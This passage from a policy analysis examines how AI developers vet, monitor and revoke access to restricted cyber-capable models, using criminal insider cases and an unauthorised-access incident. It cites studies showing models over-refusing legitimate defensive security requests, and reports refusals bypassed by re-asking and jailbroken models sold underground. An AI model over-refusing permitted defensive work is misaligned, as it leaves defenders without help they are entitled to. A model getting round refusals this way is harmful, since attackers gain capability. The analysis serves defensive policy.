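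Anthropic has a similar arrangement but publishes more of the terms. A security firm must get approval for its internal work and then apply separately for each service it sells. It has to explain who will operate the model and what customers will receive, and name a company officer who signs off on the application. The firm's staff must review the results before giving them to customers. Customers can't send requests to the model or see its raw output.

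These rules keep the client from misusing the model but don't protect the client from the firm's staff, who may know the client's weak points and can see output the client never sees. If a responder asked the model for an exploit and left it out of the final report, the client would have no way of knowing.

Requiring proof of permission also has limits. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its published rules don't require them to submit each approval. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This could keep an honest tester's model out of systems that the contract doesn't cover, but a dishonest user could include the victim's systems in the scope.

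### Monitoring and removal

Anthropic requires the programme's members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags by default. Anthropic restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review.

Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can use the programme under that exemption, at least for internal work. If one of their employees misused a model, investigators might have to rely on the organisation's own records. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. It has not said whether an administrator could delete those records, as Nickolas Sharp tried to do with Ubiquiti's logs.

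OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but gives fewer details about how it works. Approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which a company has to arrange separately. If a company with that arrangement sends requests to GPT-6 Cyber through its own software, it generally also has to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing. Approved users of either tier can still have requests blocked.

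Both developers can withdraw access when they suspect misuse. OpenAI also requires companies to report suspected misuse immediately, including any use of the model for a purpose OpenAI hasn't approved. This could help if an employer notices something wrong, though DigitalMint and Sygnia apparently didn't know about their employees' crimes until federal authorities told them.

Users can also lose access for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI can revoke an individual's approval if the person turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. Even after restoring the settings, the person must verify their identity and apply again. Anthropic can remove a firm for using the model in an unapproved client service, even if the work is lawful.

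OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the identity and purpose checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Closing an account also can't undo what the user has already done or remove an exploit they have copied to a private computer.

### How model access reaches unapproved people

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without approval on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The Next Web dates that announcement to 7 April, so the group had been using the model for about two weeks by then.

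One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. If a contractor needed only a correct guess to reach the model, the contractor's login gave more access than the job required.

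The evidence that the group had access to the model is strong. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported Bloomberg's account. The claim that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks is weaker because it came from an unnamed person. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment. This was reassuring about Anthropic's other systems, but it didn't address what the group had done with the model.

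The group gained access through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of customers would probably not have prevented this. A developer has to control its suppliers' access separately. Customers also use contractors, and Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm submit its own application. OpenAI's terms forbid companies from sharing their approved credentials with third parties.

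Resale is a different problem, because the seller deliberately provides access to strangers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of that software was originally meant for authorised testing.

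The phrase "illegal API resellers" could cover access to any commercial model, so the warning isn't evidence that anyone had resold the restricted cyber models. The NCSC also said that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. An open model may be enough for attackers who can't get approval, and they can run one without asking a developer. Approval programmes can only control access to the extra capability that the restricted models provide.

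Both developers forbid resale, and some of their login rules make it harder. An individual Daybreak user who sold a password would also have to hand over a hardware key. API keys are easier to pass on because they are text. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic makes companies turn off API keys if they use its Console, the website for managing API access. OpenAI allows API keys for Red, but by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. A seller could get around all of this by personally typing in buyers' requests.

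The same login rules also protect accounts from being stolen rather than sold by the approved user. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access users to log in with a method that resists phishing. Until then, that tier allows API keys only if they expire within seven days. A thief who steals a key on its second day could still use it for up to five more days, unless the company or Anthropic notices and cancels it.

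A dishonest approved user doesn't need to steal or buy access. Ryan Goldberg worked for a genuine incident response firm, so he had a good reason to ask about malware and break-ins. With a model like these in 2023, he could have logged in with his own key from a company laptop and described the next victim as a client.

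## What approving a firm leaves unchecked

Nobody has reported that Goldberg, or anyone else convicted or charged in the earlier cases, used a restricted cyber model. The BlackCat attacks took place in 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic offered such access. How the developers' checks would have worked on these people is therefore hypothetical.

There is little evidence so far about misuse of the restricted models themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case involving its Fable or Mythos models was distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic did not add Mythos to its verification programme until October, after that period had ended.

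### Three checks and four kinds of offender

The table shows how firm-level vetting, individual vetting and use monitoring by an AI developer would probably have worked in four situations.

| Person | Firm-level vetting | Individual vetting | Monitoring of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder who attacks outsiders (Goldberg) | Misses him | Probably misses him | May catch him if he uses his work account |
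| Negotiator who leaks clients' secrets (Martino) | Misses him | Probably misses him | Misses him, because the leaks needed no AI |
| Owner who deceives clients (as alleged of Pinhasi) | May catch him if someone tests the firm's claims | Probably misses him | Probably misses him |
| Professional with a known conviction (van der Stap after 2023) | Reveals nothing about him | Finds the conviction if it covers criminal records | May catch new misuse of his work account |

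Sygnia was a legitimate international company, so it would have passed a check. A check on Goldberg would have found an experienced manager with no reported convictions. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching him, because attacking a company takes technical work that he might have asked a model to do. A request for a script that copies files wouldn't show whose files he wanted. But if he had connected the model to a company's network, a reviewer with a list of Sygnia's clients could have noticed that the company wasn't on it. A warning after the group's first two attacks, in May 2023, might have spared the three companies it attacked later.

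Monitoring catches some offenders. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, using automated safeguards and investigations. Nobody knows how many it missed, and a working security professional would be harder to spot than most because the job involves many requests that look suspicious.

Martino's leaks were chat messages about insurance and bargaining. He could write them without AI, so neither monitoring a model nor refusing him access to one would have stopped them. He also took part in the attacks with Goldberg, and monitoring might have helped there.

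No court has convicted Pinhasi. If the allegations against him are true, a developer that relied on MonsterCloud's registration, customers and endorsements would have approved a dishonest firm. Sending the firm test files, as Wosar did, might have exposed it, but repeating that for every applicant would be a lot of work. Monitoring would have found little, because the alleged fraud consisted of buying keys and lying about it.

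Van der Stap's employer, Neo Security, was a real firm and knew about his conviction. An identity check would only have confirmed his name. A criminal records check would have found the conviction, but someone would still have had to judge how he was likely to behave in future. No court has tried him on the 2026 allegations, so it isn't known whether he committed a new crime that monitoring could have detected.

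### The case against relying on the firm

A developer that approves a firm is also trusting people it has never assessed, including some the firm hasn't hired yet. In April 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's ID check focused on the organisation and not on individual users. Business customers can still go through an organisation-level check.

The firm may also judge its own staff poorly. It usually sees only what they do at work, and it has a commercial reason not to discover or announce that it employed a criminal. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) makes the related point about competence that a developer's decision to admit a company doesn't mean the company is ready to use cyber AI.

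*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, suggests two ways to vet individuals as well as firms. Developers could ask for information about the specific staff who would use the more powerful systems, and an independent body could accredit individuals as cyber experts, who could keep their accreditation when they change jobs. But Goldberg was an expert, so he would have passed a test of expertise. For the riskiest models, the proposal would limit access to secured terminals in controlled facilities. Trenchant protected its exploits in a similar way, but Williams still removed them on a portable drive.

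A record of useful security research doesn't prove honesty either. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had broken into and extorted. A developer might accept such payments as evidence of legitimate work.

### Replies in defence of firm-level vetting

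The same offenders might have passed individual checks. Accounts of their cases mention no earlier convictions for Goldberg, Martino or Williams, and Williams had worked for an intelligence agency. As a way to predict who will commit a crime, checking each of them would have added cost and probably made no difference.

However, verifying identity is useful even if it doesn't predict who will misuse a model, because it ties an account to a person. A developer that catches someone misusing a model can then recognise them if they apply again through another employer.

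Firms can also supervise the work and pay for any damage, which most individuals can't. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires customers, except some government bodies, to cover what OpenAI owes to third parties because of a violation involving their approved access. The usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A firm with enough money to lose therefore has a strong reason to supervise its staff. Supervision can still fail, as it did at DigitalMint and Sygnia, which already had their reputations at stake.

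Vetting each user would also delay honest defenders, who probably far outnumber the offenders. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though it says high demand is slowing the Red Team reviews. If it also spent two weeks vetting every new user, a firm with 75 users that replaced a fifth of them each year would have 15 newcomers, who would lose a total of 30 weeks of access. That is less than 1% of the 3,900 weeks the firm would otherwise have, but the delay would badly hurt a firm that had to bring in extra responders during a large attack.

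Refusals can be worse than delays. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests to AI models from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. They counted vague answers as refusals. The models refused 12.2% of all requests, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and 43.8% of those about making systems more secure.

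The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed this statement from the refused requests, the refusal rate for the authorised group fell to 13.7%, so the wording probably caused most of the difference. Attackers also claim to be authorised, and the models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse.

The models dated from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But anyone can still type that they have permission. A developer that wants to help defenders without helping everyone else needs evidence from outside the conversation, and approving firms is a relatively quick way to get some.

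### What freely available models can already do

Vetting achieves less if a rejected applicant can download a similar model. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

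One AISI test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. A run cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus. GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A beginner might be stuck there, but someone with Goldberg's skills might be able to do the difficult step by hand and let the model continue. Open models may therefore be especially useful to the people whom professional vetting is supposed to check.

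Safeguards on open models are also weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Another open model occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that criminals can also buy "jailbroken" models, with safeguards already bypassed, on underground marketplaces.

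Cheap models can make up for some of their weakness because users can afford to let them try a task many times. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in which mid-priced models, some of them open, could largely complete moderately complex tasks that such models had struggled with six months earlier.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with what he takes to be the view of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies, that it is no longer possible to keep AI's offensive capabilities from malicious users. This is persuasive for capabilities open models already have, but less so for those of the newest closed models. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in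 April. On 2 December, Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, whereas its July networks contained deliberate weaknesses.

If the four-to-seven-month gap held, open models might do the same by the middle of 2027. Restricting the newest models would then give defenders a few months to find and fix flaws first. This favours strict checks on the newest capabilities and looser ones as free models catch up, because investigating a responder's past before granting access protects hardly anyone once the capability is free to download.

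### Combining the checks

A developer could combine several controls so that one might work where another fails. If three controls each caught 30% of offenders and worked independently, together they would catch

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

But real controls often share a weakness. If half the offenders never used their approved accounts for crime, and the controls could detect only misuse of those accounts, the total would fall to about 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why adding more controls on the same account has limited value.

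**Named accounts** would give every user a separate login tied to a verified identity, with no shared keys. This would make a responder like Goldberg easier to trace and might deter him. It would also create a list of people with access to advanced hacking tools, and criminals and foreign spies would like to steal that list.

Thieves can also steal the accounts themselves. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that attackers hijack companies' AI access and resell it, leaving some victims with bills of more than $100,000 in a day. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report stole one AI key that worked for them for about three weeks. A dishonest employee could blame a thief for their own misuse, much as Sharp did. Requiring a physical security key would make the excuse less believable.

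**Written authorisation from the client.** The developer could require a firm to register a client's permission before its staff used the model on that client's systems. This would hinder a responder or tester who wanted to attack an organisation that wasn't a client. The permission should reach the developer separately from the user's requests, so that the user can't simply invent it. A dishonest firm owner could still forge a contract, so the developer would need to confirm it with the client, using contact details found independently of the firm.

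Many clients would dislike this, because it would tell the AI developer about a break-in they might not have announced. An outside body could keep the contract and give the developer only a case number, the permitted systems and an end date, but the names of the systems might still identify the client. In an emergency, a company whose email is down can't easily sign a form, so responders might need a day of provisional access. The control would also miss a user who asked for a general hacking tool without naming a target.

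If the developer or another outside body kept the logs, neither an employee nor the firm's owner could alter or delete them. The logs would help investigators most after someone became suspicious. The convicted offenders' cases suggest that they would have to be kept for a long time. If logs had been deleted after a year, the entries for the first known offence would probably have been gone by the time investigators acted in six of the seven cases where that delay is known.

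Full logs of a firm's use of an AI model might contain a client's passwords, security weaknesses and stolen files, and keeping them for years would give thieves more to steal. One compromise is to delete the full text after a few months and keep only the user, time, case number and type of task for longer. Investigators could then see that a responder had worked on an unregistered system, but not what the model had produced. No log would show what the user did after copying the model's answer to another computer.

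Someone independent has to read the logs and compare them with the firm's real work. OpenAI tells companies to name both the person running their first Daybreak workflow and a reviewer. A reviewer who is a colleague may notice mistakes but could hesitate to accuse a friend or a boss. An owner-run firm would need a reviewer from outside. That reviewer would catch an owner who misused the model, but not one who lied to clients about ransom payments.

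A reviewer gains access to clients' secrets and could also be dishonest. Splitting the review between two people can reduce this risk. One could check whether each job had the client's permission without seeing the technical details, and the other could open the full record only if something didn't match.

Access should end when someone leaves the approved team, and the developer should pause it when there is good evidence of misuse. Both should happen promptly because AI-assisted attacks can be fast. Anthropic describes one in which the attacker went from a single stolen developer token, which works much like a password, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to Fortune, the private group that reached Mythos Preview still had access when the press reported on it.

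Quick removal would limit further harm by a responder, an owner or a previously convicted tester, but only after someone had noticed a problem. It would do little harm to privacy, but a false alarm could leave a client without its main responder during an attack. The firm could reduce that risk by having a second approved person ready to take over. Removing a single user is usually fairer than cutting off the whole firm, and it gives the firm less reason to hide what it knows.

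OpenAI's rule on reporting suspected misuse would not cover a negotiator's secret deal with criminals if the negotiator never used the model for it. A broader rule could require a firm to tell the developer when it suspends someone over suspected hacking, extortion or theft of client data. Under such a rule, DigitalMint could have reported Martino when it suspended him in April 2025. The leaks had ended by then, but the report could have stopped him from using a cyber model at his next job.

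Of the six controls, this one poses the greatest risk to innocent people. Under such a rule, the Trenchant developer who took the blame for Williams's thefts might have lost access to AI models while Williams kept his. The police may also want a firm to keep quiet, since a sudden loss of access could warn a suspect. The duty to report could therefore apply only to formal steps such as a suspension or charge, allow a delay when investigators ask for one, and require the AI developer to delete the report if the person is cleared. Owners might not report investigations into themselves, so in those cases the AI developer would have to rely on the authorities or public records.

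### People with old convictions

A developer could refuse access to anyone with a relevant conviction. This would be simple, but it would exclude many people for each offender it stopped. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 security staff in the earlier example have an old fraud conviction, and that 10 of the 100,000 are offenders. In the ACFE study, 4% of offenders had such a conviction. At that rate, the 1,000 people excluded would include 0.4 offenders on average, or one in 2,500, which is four times the rate among the staff as a whole.

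The 1,000 is a made-up figure, and the ACFE study concerned fraud by existing employees. The average also covers very different cases, from someone who committed a minor fraud 20 years ago to van der Stap, who had reoffended after a programme for young offenders and had only recently left prison. A developer could reasonably have refused him the strongest tools on that record, whether or not the new allegations were true.

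It is fairer to consider what the person did, how long ago, how old they were, and what they have done since. Someone with a serious but older hacking conviction might start with defensive tools and have a colleague approve each test, with a fixed date for reviewing these limits. Supervision is meaningless if the person is in charge of the work, as van der Stap was at Neo Security.

The developers' published eligibility rules don't mention old convictions. Because Anthropic leaves background checks to employers, two people with the same record could get different answers at different firms. A published rule would help applicants and the firms considering them.

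Applicants also need to know why they were refused, particularly if the developer has confused them with someone else. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and suggests stronger evidence, but a conviction won't have changed by then. Applicants who don't know the reason can't show that the record is wrong, or that it is 15 years old and they have worked honestly since.

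An arrest justifies a weaker response than a conviction. If police arrest someone over a recent hacking case, a developer has good reason to pause that person's access while it reviews the evidence. It should restore access if the authorities drop the case or a court acquits the person, unless its own records show misuse.
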